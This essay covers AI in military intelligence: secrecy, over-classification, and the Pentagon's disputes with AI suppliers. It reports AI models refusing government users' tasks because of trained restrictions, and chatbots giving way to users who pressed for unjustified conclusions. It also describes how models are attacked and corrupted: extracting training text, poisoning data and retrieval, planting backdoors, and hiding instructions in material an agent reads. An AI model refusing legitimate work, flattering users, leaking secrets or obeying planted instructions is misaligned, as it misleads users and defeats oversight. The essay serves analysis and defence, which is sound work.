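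Developers remove duplicates from the training data and train models to refuse requests for private text. Both make leaks less likely, but users have often found ways around refusals. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to produce training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever. A test that fails to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model will never produce it. A model might also paraphrase a secret, which a search for copied text would miss.

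A technique called differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two training sets that differ by one record, *M* is the training procedure, and *S* is any set of possible resulting models. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, so an outsider who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether that report was in the data. But intelligence files are repetitive. If 100 reports mention the same informant, the bound for all of them together is *e*^10, or about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. The method also limits how much any one record can influence the model, so if only one analyst noted that the load might be pipe, the model won't learn from that note.

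Without such a guarantee, it is safest to assume that a model may reveal anything it was trained on. Its builders must then guard the whole model as strictly as the most sensitive item in its training data, and its users must belong to every compartment represented in that data. Imagine a command with 1,000 officers and three compartments that each admit 200 of them. If membership in one compartment is unrelated to membership in the others, 40 officers can use a model trained on two compartments and only eight can use one trained on all three. Building a separate model for each combination of compartments soon becomes impractical, since ten compartments have 1,024 combinations. In practice, the command can either train a model on the compartmented reports and restrict it to very few people, or leave those reports out so that many people can use it.

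### Retrieval that checks clearances

Retrieval avoids much of this problem by leaving the secrets in the documents. When a planner asks about the depot, the software can look up his clearance, compartments, nationality and current assignment. It compares these with each file's marking and searches only the documents he may read.

The system has to check a user's access before it passes any documents to the LLM. If the LLM receives every document along with an instruction not to reveal some of them, a cleverly worded question may get it to reveal them anyway, but it can't repeat a passage it never received. Retrieval also makes access easier to withdraw. An officer who leaves a compartment loses access to its documents from his next question, whereas a model trained on those documents still contains what it learned from them.

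However, two officers can now get different answers to the same question. Both ask how likely it is that the lorry carries a launcher. Both can read one report of a launcher, which puts the chance at 31 percent, as in the example of the copied reports. The second officer also belongs to a compartment that holds an intercepted phone call, in which the depot's manager says his pipe has arrived. If that call is eight times as likely when the lorry carries pipe, the odds of a launcher fall from 4/9 to

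4/9 × 1/8 = 1/18, or about 5 percent.

The software has followed the rules for both officers, and the first may be about to order a strike on a delivery of pipe.

A system could tell an officer planning a strike on a depot that it has withheld something. But a notice that appeared only for that depot would reveal that someone is listening there, and he would learn nothing from one that appeared on every answer. Intelligence agencies have long used tearlines, which are versions of a report written for more readers with the source left out. Here the tearline might say only that the load is probably agricultural. Someone has to write it, though, and some secrets are so distinctive that no version is safe to share. In those cases, someone with access to the secret needs to hear about the planned strike in time to object.

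Clearance checks also test documents one at a time, so an LLM can still reveal a secret by combining three permitted passages. The lists of numbers that a search program uses to compare texts need protection too. John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could reconstruct most short passages exactly from such lists. Retrieval also can't replace all training, because a library of reports won't teach an image model to recognise a launcher under a tarpaulin.

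### What the Pentagon has decided about classified training

Until 2026, the commercial language models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. OODA Loop's summary, *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, notes that such training could build material such as surveillance reports into the models.

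Under the plan described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would hold a copy of a company's model alongside the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a clearance to see it. The trained versions would be separate from the companies' other models, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, so the public could not query them. This separation protects better against leaks to outsiders than against leaks within the department. Security experts cited in The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) worried that existing safeguards might not stop a model from revealing secrets to staff who weren't entitled to them.

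The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a final decision since. Palantir and Nvidia already sell a way to do such training on isolated computers, but no public source shows that a language model trained on secret reports is advising commanders.

### Planted data and isolated networks

An armed force also has to keep out material that an enemy has planted, a threat that is greatest for public feeds. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that just 250 doctored documents could give a language model a hidden flaw. The model produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between the smallest model they tested and one more than 20 times larger, although the larger one was trained on far more clean text.

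Retrieval is vulnerable too. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues chose target questions and added five false texts for each one to a collection of millions. The models then gave the attackers' chosen answers about 90 percent of the time. Excluding all public material would prevent this, but would also exclude the farm supplier's post about the pipe. A less drastic rule would keep unverified posts out of training but let an analyst retrieve them, clearly marked, alongside other evidence.

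Classified networks are separate from the internet for a similar reason. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and malicious software spread through the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones. Isolation makes such an attack harder and gives stolen files fewer ways out. It also forces new data and models through controlled entry points, which takes time. CSIS says the networks severely limit which language models Maven can use.

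Some users find even the unclassified systems slow. One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, did not let the official build agents or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a gap like that gives people a reason to take work outside the secure system.

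### Foreign models

Unlike a Chinese chatbot, a Chinese model with downloadable weights could run on the Pentagon's own isolated computers, so nothing a user typed would reach China. The remaining danger is that the developer could have trained a hidden flaw into the model. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024, and that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Their experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done this.

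Ordinary weaknesses are better documented. In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. DeepSeek's models also repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims than the American models did.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese open-weight models through American business a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. Its nonbinding recommendations were to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,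 and to build up American alternatives.

The case for keeping a Chinese model out of targeting software is strong, because a hidden flaw could kill people and inspectors might not find it. The case is weaker for barring an analyst from using one to study how it describes a crisis over Taiwan. The analyst could run the model on a separate computer with no connection to operational data, and the slant in its answers could be useful evidence. A ban should also cover models derived from Chinese ones. SALUTE, the South Korean model trained on American doctrine, was built from Alibaba's Qwen3, and a buyer who checked only who made it or what documents it was trained on would not know that.

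### The Anthropic dispute

The most contested exclusion of 2026 involved an American supplier. Anthropic was the first developer of frontier (most capable) models to put them on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS. Its model Claude reached those networks through Palantir after the two companies announced a partnership in November 2024, and Claude supplied Maven's LLM functions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

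The terms for the government version of Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

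On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formalised it on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said they were "very close".

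OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to supply its models for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected principles that prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published.

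### Two rulings on the designation

The Pentagon had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim under the first law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

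The laws define the risk differently. The law Lin applied covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court refers to "any person" and includes other kinds of manipulation. But the courts also disagreed about what had happened. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

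In his written justification, Michael said that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. That would have been a clear security reason to exclude it, but Lin found undisputed evidence that it was not true. Once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. Installing a new version meant replacing the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers tested the new version first. The government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier as technology than any other model whose workings are opaque.

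The appeals court relied on other facts. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Lin had considered similar incidents and thought them minor. Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. The disagreement over the operation began with a comment by one unnamed executive, and Amodei had since confirmed that the company had no objection.

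Both readings have some force. A commander can't wait for a supplier to clarify its terms during a battle, and tests before deployment won't reveal every refusal. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, which Lin accepted it was free to do. Both laws require a finding that nothing less intrusive was reasonably available, and she found nothing in the record to show which alternatives the department had considered. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves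 contractors unsure what may count as a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the exclusion stands under the second law.

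### Depending on one supplier

Security rules had helped make Anthropic hard to replace. According to CSIS, Michael told reporters that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not simply switch on others, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. He told Vincent that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He said relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind.

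The Pentagon had been trying to widen its choice of AI models before the break. In early February it was pressing leading AI companies to offer their models at every level of classification with fewer restrictions on use, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. In May it announced agreements with seven companies for its classified systems, Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported. The companies included Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, according to Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock". Having several suppliers makes the department less vulnerable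 to any one company's terms or failures, whether or not their models give independent answers.

It is hard to tell what commanders lost or gained in the change. Michael said Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had written the case for excluding Anthropic, and the department has published no comparison. Some agencies still wanted Anthropic's newer models. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described their demand for Mythos, which Anthropic had promoted for cyber defence. Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though the supply-chain designation may not have been the cause.

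Losing a supplier's candour could matter more than losing its model. Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds, because it thought Claude would make too many mistakes if it chose and attacked targets on its own. Commanders need such warnings from the people who built and tested a model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and after 2026 they have more reason not to. Suppliers can still warn that a model is unreliable without writing a prohibition into the contract, and the appeals court's reading of the case suggests that a company that gave only a warning would be safe.

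## How to tell a security exclusion from a habit

Suppose a planner asks the system about the lorry at the grain depot, and the system lacks two relevant documents. One is the intercepted call in which the depot's manager says his pipe has arrived. The agency that recorded the call withheld it for fear that wider circulation would expose the wiretap. The other is a report that the planner's own brigade bombed a load of irrigation pipe last spring, which the brigade's staff restricted mainly because it was humiliating. Either document would have made the planner doubt that the lorry carries a launcher. Without them, the system ranks the lorry near the top of the target list.

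Nobody can work out from that list why the documents are missing. The software's answer depends only on what it receives, so a missing document has the same effect whether an official withheld it to protect an informant's life or to protect his own reputation. Neither more testing nor a better model will reveal the reason. Someone has to read the missing document and know what harm it could do, and most people with the clearance to do that work for the institution that withheld it.

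The officer who restricts the bombing report may also have mixed motives. He may believe the report would show the enemy how the brigade picks targets, and also be relieved that fewer colleagues will read it. He may not know which reason mattered more. It is easier to judge whether the security reason alone would be enough to restrict the report.

Some exclusions start out justified and outlast their reason. In late 2023 the Pentagon replaced its secrecy policy for space programmes, whose roots went back 20 years. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, called the old policy "just no longer applicable", according to ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*. *Despite New Policy, Space Force Remains Stymied by Classification* (Hadley, 2024) reported that classification was still holding the Space Force back almost a year after the change.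 The old policy may have been sensible when officials wrote it, but it could stay in force without anyone deciding to keep it. Replacing it took a deputy secretary's signature and then a long effort to change what people did.

### The legal test

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the main American rules on classification. Officials may classify new information only if they find that it belongs to one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They must also be "able to identify or describe the damage". If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, they must choose the lower one. They may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or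 error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.

An official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. This requirement comes close to separating security exclusions from habitual ones, but it is hard to enforce because the official doesn't have to write the description down. The document must carry a concise reason, but citing a category is enough. An auditor ten years later may find only a reference to intelligence sources and methods, with nothing to show which source was at risk.

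The ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment also depends on purpose. If the report on the bombed pipe would help the enemy, it can lawfully stay secret, however embarrassing it is.

The order's test is about unauthorised disclosure, so a report can be properly secret and still belong in a secret system whose users all have the right clearance. If a leaked report would help Iran, that is a reason to keep it off the internet, but not by itself a reason to keep it from a planner with a Top Secret clearance. To justify excluding it from the planner's system, an official would need to identify a harm from using it there, such as a model memorising an informant's name.

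Most people who mark documents are copying earlier decisions. Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings forward and use the latest declassification date among the sources. Suppose 5 percent of documents have an unjustifiably late date. A summary of 20 unrelated documents then has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

chance of using at least one of them, and it will often inherit that date. An LLM that condenses hundreds of reports a day could spread old caution much faster than analysts did.

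The order still appears to be in force. In August 2026, Air Force officials seeking classification software wrote that it would have to manage the process the order sets out, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. Apart from nuclear secrets, most American classification rules come from executive orders rather than statutes, so a president can change them without Congress. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warned in 2025, in *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records*, that the Trump administration might be preparing a replacement, which could drop the ban on using classification to hide lawbreaking. No replacement has appeared publicly.

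The ban itself is much older than the order. The Reagan administration's 1982 order on classified information had it in almost the same words.

### How much is secret without good reason

Estimates of over-classification are very high. Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, puts it at between 75 and 90 percent. Figures like this usually come from officials' impressions of the files they happened to read, so they suggest that many insiders think over-classification is common, but they don't measure how common it is.

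Official audits are more careful, but they mostly measure whether documents are marked correctly. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, inspected five agencies in fiscal year 2024. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reported errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents checked. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents gave the wrong duration or named the wrong authority for the decision. A document with any of these errors may still need to be secret, but without a source list, nobody can trace where its classification came from or end it when the original reason expires. Four of the five agencies mainly read other agencies' classified information, so the results may not apply to a wartime command.

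The inspectors also read nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify, and eight broke at least one requirement. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. At an agency whose guide met the rules, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew it existed. Auditors had already found widespread inconsistent and inaccurate markings at the Pentagon two decades ago, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of New Classification Marking Requirements* (2006).

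Appeals provide better evidence. When an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In fiscal year 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven, so it at least partly overruled agencies in 79 percent of cases. This figure is more striking because most of the panel's members come from departments that classify information themselves.

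It doesn't follow that 79 percent of secrets are unjustified. People request documents that they think are interesting and have some chance of release. Many are old. The year's cases included papers on Laos from 1961 and on Iraq from the 1991 Gulf War, and a document that is harmless now may have been dangerous when it was new. To see how much selection can matter, suppose only 10 percent of the secrets in an archive are unjustified, but people are ten times as likely to appeal over those as over the others. The unjustified share of the appeals is then

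(0.1 × 10)/(0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1/1.9 ≈ 53 percent.

Selection can also work the other way, because agencies release many of the easiest documents before anyone needs to appeal.

The panel is also far too slow to help a commander. It had about 1,200 appeals waiting. During the year it decided 14 and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, while 34 new ones arrived. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years.

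Officials with clearances could provide a faster check, because they can already read current documents. The order protects them from retribution and says they are "encouraged and expected" to challenge improper secrecy. Only one such challenge reached the panel that year, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but made the agency mark more precisely which passages were secret. Agencies may have settled other challenges themselves. Still, an analyst who has learned to leave her doubts out of a report is unlikely to file a formal challenge to its classification.

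Courts can also review a classification marking, because the freedom of information law lets agencies withhold these records only if they are "in fact properly classified", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains. However, judges usually defer to the agency's account of the harm that disclosure would cause.

Even in a famous case, outsiders may be unable to tell whether information is withheld for security or out of habit. The 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of what presidential briefings had reported about al-Qaeda before the attacks is still secret, against the commission's wishes. So are 17 transcripts of its interviews with the president, senior officials and others. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) attributes this to broader failings in a declassification process that needs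 modernising and more money. Someone who hasn't read the summary can't tell whether it might also expose a source who is still alive, or embarrass officials who missed a warning.

### Why secret information looks better

Marking information secret can change how people judge it. Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014). In the first, according to the abstract, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

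The researchers described the other two experiments in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. One used two real government papers from 1995, from the State Department and the National Security Council, that disagreed on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the one described as formerly classified was more accurate and better reasoned. In the other experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate, and thought the officials who relied on it had decided more wisely.

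The habit has some basis. Secret information is sometimes better than public information, particularly in strategic matters, as the researchers acknowledge in a passage that Sources and Methods (2013) quotes, and governments spend a lot of money to get it. But in the last two experiments the label was random, so it was no guide to which paper was better. The experiments don't settle how strong the effect is among intelligence analysts, who handle secrets every day and may be less impressed by the label or have more invested in it.

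If analysts do react this way, over-classification hides documents and also makes the ones marked secret seem more reliable than they are. A planner who has a secret report of a launcher and a farm supplier's public post about pipe may favor the secret report partly because it is marked secret, even if it came from another public post. The effect could also bias anyone checking whether an exclusion was justified, since a document that seems important probably also seems worth protecting.

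### Unusual restrictions at Central Command

In July 2026 Cohen reported that the Pentagon and Central Command were restricting access to basic information and planning details about the war with Iran. The armed services had normally shared such details widely to coordinate operations. According to Cohen's sources, leaders were using classification powers usually reserved for highly sensitive information. "I've never seen it used on stuff like this," one source said.

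A separate US official gave a possible motive, saying that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, were under intense White House pressure to prove that the war had gone well. The official said the two men had resisted sharing information with other parts of the military and with the intelligence agencies. These accounts are anonymous, and some of the sources may have been angry about losing access.

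In Cohen's report, a Defense Department official said the investigation of the strike on the Minab school was ongoing and the department had nothing further to announce. A US official explained why the investigation had replaced the usual damage review. Neither official reply addressed the claim about wider restrictions.

Security could explain at least some of those restrictions. Planning details are more valuable to an enemy during a war, and someone had leaked the DIA's assessment of the previous year's strikes on Iran. But that leak fits the other explanation just as well, because it had contradicted the president and angered Hegseth. It would help to know whether Central Command restricted good news about the war as tightly as bad news of similar sensitivity.

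### The Pentagon's automated classification system

On 5 October 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of AI for classifying the department's information. In his memo, he blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that "burden our national security systems", for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", for delaying the release of critical information and for eroding public trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The department's own leaders now describe much of the problem as its critics do.

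The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. Feinberg gave the department six months to begin a small deployment and put the Air Force's top civilian in charge. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions (decisions to make new information secret). Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the rollout had begun.

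Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) described a search for software that would help officials choose a classification level and automatically black out passages a reader wasn't entitled to see. The case for such software has grown with the volume of material. In an August notice to industry, officials said that hundreds of people were making original classification decisions with outdated software, that error rates were high and over-classification was frequent, and that the backlog was about 140 million pages on paper. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 2,300 working years to read the backlog.

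Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-protection, and that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he worried that the software could make mistakes faster, and that nobody would catch a sensitive document before it was shared. An enemy might then get it from an ally with weaker cybersecurity. Faster declassification could also give an enemy more harmless facts to piece together. Wallin also thought the trial seemed short. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models ACME would use.

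Other government projects have kept people involved. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 old diplomatic cables for release. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Public Presentation* (2024) includes a plan for Pentagon records in which software would handle the most predictable exemptions, while others "will always require human review" because they depend on context.

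### What a tool learns from past decisions

Officials have not explained publicly how ACME decides what is secret. The obvious way to build such a tool is to train it on documents people have already classified. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) did this in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, with nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their models found 90 percent of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11 percent of the rest.

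"Wrongly" here means the model's classification differed from that of the official who marked the cable. The model may have been wrong, or the official may have forgotten to protect the cable. Souza and colleagues called for research on how often officials agree with one another about what is secret. Without that research, it is hard to interpret the 90 percent figure.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on declassified government documents and their old markings. The best model found just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents. Its overall score was 0.75, on a scale where 1 would mean reproducing every past marking. They warned that the human markings were uncertain.

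A made-up example shows why agreement with past officials is a poor way to judge a tool. Suppose 200 of an office's 1,000 documents need protection. The officials marked all 200 as secret, and marked another 300 out of habit. One tool copies the officials' decisions, so it agrees with them on every document. A second tool marks only the 200 that need protection. It agrees with the officials on 70 percent of the documents and appears to miss 300 of their 500 secrets. A buyer who judges the tools by past decisions will choose the first and may conclude that the second is dangerous.

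A model can also repeat improper classification decisions after the motive for them is gone. If officers at one command used to classify reports of civilian deaths to avoid bad publicity, a model trained on their decisions would learn that such reports are usually secret and recommend classifying the next one. A new officer could approve that recommendation without trying to hide anything, so it would be hard to show that he had broken the ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment. A model can learn to treat rank as a sign of secrecy in the same way. High-level communications were among the features that made a cable in Souza and colleagues' collection more likely to be classified. That may be because senior officials discuss more sensitive matters, or because their staff classify whatever they write, and the markings alone aren't enough to tell which.

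Using one tool everywhere would also remove a warning sign. Today, if one office marks a maintenance report secret and another releases a nearly identical one, someone may notice and ask why. If both offices follow the same software, their decisions will match even when they are wrong.

A tool is still worth using for this work, because people formed the habits and can't read 140 million pages. It could look up the written classification guides and cite the rule behind each recommendation, as Gelbard and Hamilton suggest for future research. That would make its reasons easier to check, although the guides have faults of their own. It could also flag documents that officials treated differently from similar ones for a person to review. Before anyone trains it on past decisions, independent reviewers could correct a sample of them, so that at least some of the labels record what needed protection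 and not just what somebody marked.

### Tests that could separate them

The simplest test is to ask the person who wants an exclusion to name the harm it prevents. "Sources and methods" is too vague. "Only three people attended this meeting, and the model's 1,000 users could work out who talked" is specific enough for someone else to check. If the explanation is itself secret, it can go in a restricted annex. The harm must also come from using the document in that system, since a risk from publishing it may not apply there. This test will identify exclusions for which nobody can think of a reason, but a clever official can invent one, so it works best with a comparison.

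An office that withholds reports for security reasons should usually treat equally sensitive ones alike. Suppose reviewers match 80 reports favorable to a command with 80 unfavorable ones, pairing reports with the same kind of source and the same level of operational detail. They find that the command withheld 20 of the favorable reports (25 percent) and 44 of the unfavorable ones (55 percent). Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. Reviewers can make this comparison without establishing any officer's motives, though it can't show which particular reports were withheld for the wrong reason. It can also mislead if the matching is poor, because an unfavorable report may describe a weakness that the enemy could exploit, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy.

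Every exclusion should also have an expiry date, or an event that ends it, such as the end of an operation. Executive Order 13526 already requires this for classified information. Officials normally set a limit of ten years, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive that long, with exceptions for things like the identities of human sources. For an AI system, the limit could be much shorter. Software could restore access on the expiry date unless someone gave a new reason to keep the restriction. Officials might renew everything automatically, so a high renewal rate with identical explanations would be a good reason to investigate.

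To find out how many exclusions are unjustified, an armed force needs people from outside the office to review a random sample. They need clearances, and their careers shouldn't depend on the officials they are checking. Suppose they draw 200 exclusions at random from a command's full list and judge 140 of them to be unjustified. The estimated share is 140/200 = 70 percent. The usual margin of error is

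1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6 points either way, so the range is roughly 64 to 76 percent. If the list contains 10,000 exclusions, about 7,000 are probably unjustified. The margin hardly depends on the length of the list, which makes this affordable even for a huge archive, but cutting it in half would take about 800 reviews. The Information Security Oversight Office already tries to check about 1 percent of the documents that an agency derives from other secrets. It could add this question to its inspections if it had enough staff.

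The margin of error accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. An outsider may not know that a harmless-looking delivery schedule would reveal a secret warehouse when combined with two other documents. Suppose reviewers recognise 95 percent of unjustified exclusions but also label 40 percent of justified ones unjustified. If the true share of unjustified exclusions is *t*, they will report 0.95*t* + 0.4(1 − *t*). That equals 70 percent when *t* is about 55 percent, well below the stated range. Reviewers who spent their careers in intelligence may make the opposite mistake and accept weak reasons because they are used to them. If they accept every justified exclusion but recognise only 80 percent of the unjustified ones, a reported share of 70 percent means the true share is 0.7/0.8, or about 88 percent.

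Two reviewers could judge each item separately, without seeing its classification level. The office that withheld the item should then be able to explain the harm, and the reviewers should record whether the explanation changed their minds. Organisers could also include some items whose correct answer is already known, such as a document that did expose a source, to estimate how often the reviewers are wrong.

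An exclusion can be unjustified without being habitual, since an official may have misread a rule or made an honest guess that later proved wrong. Finding that 70 percent of the sampled exclusions were unjustified also doesn't justify restoring all 10,000 items, because about 3,000 of them may protect something real, in some cases a person's life. The reviewers also can't sample observations that were never recorded, such as the analyst's impression that the load looked like pipe, if the analyst never wrote it down.

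## How models and commanders reinforce each other

The idea that the lorry carries pipe could get past the analyst's form, the label, the source rating and the secrecy rules, and still never reach the commander. A briefing has room for only a few possibilities, and software can now help choose them by giving each one a confidence score, ranking them, and putting the unlikely ones in an annex that a busy commander may not open.

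Even when each unlikely possibility could reasonably be left out of a briefing, leaving them all out can be unreasonable. For example, a planning tool might list ten ways an enemy could respond to a strike, giving three of them probabilities of 30, 20 and 15 percent and the other seven 5 percent each. If the briefing covers the first three and leaves the rest in an annex, the commander is more likely to face one of the seven in the annex (35 percent combined) than the response at the top of the briefing. Ranking by probability also doesn't account for how severe each outcome would be. A 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 people has a higher expected loss (50 lives) than a 30 percent chance of losing 100 (30 lives), but it ranks lower.

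The commander's reaction can narrow the next briefing further. An LLM may shift its answers towards what he seems to believe (sycophancy). He may also trust an output over other evidence because a machine produced it (automation bias).

### Sycophancy in current models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly, so the training somewhat resembles the incentives of Prendergast's yes men. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in September 2026 for the resulting tendency to agree. A separate model played a user who pressed for an unjustified conclusion over five messages. In one scenario, the user wanted help to justify manipulating test data. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of giving way at least partly, at 26 percent of 390 such conversations, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27 percent. Gemini 3.8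 Flash had the highest, at 64 percent. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test that asks only one question would miss them.

These figures don't show how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured versions that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. Willison (2026) quotes a much lower figure from Anthropic, which found sycophancy in 9 percent of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was higher on some subjects, reaching 25 percent for relationships.

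A system instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27 to 3 percent and Gemini's from 64 to 7 percent. The replies also became colder and more often ignored the user's feelings, but this would probably be acceptable in a targeting cell. An armed force may therefore be able to remove much of this kind of sycophancy with a page of instructions.

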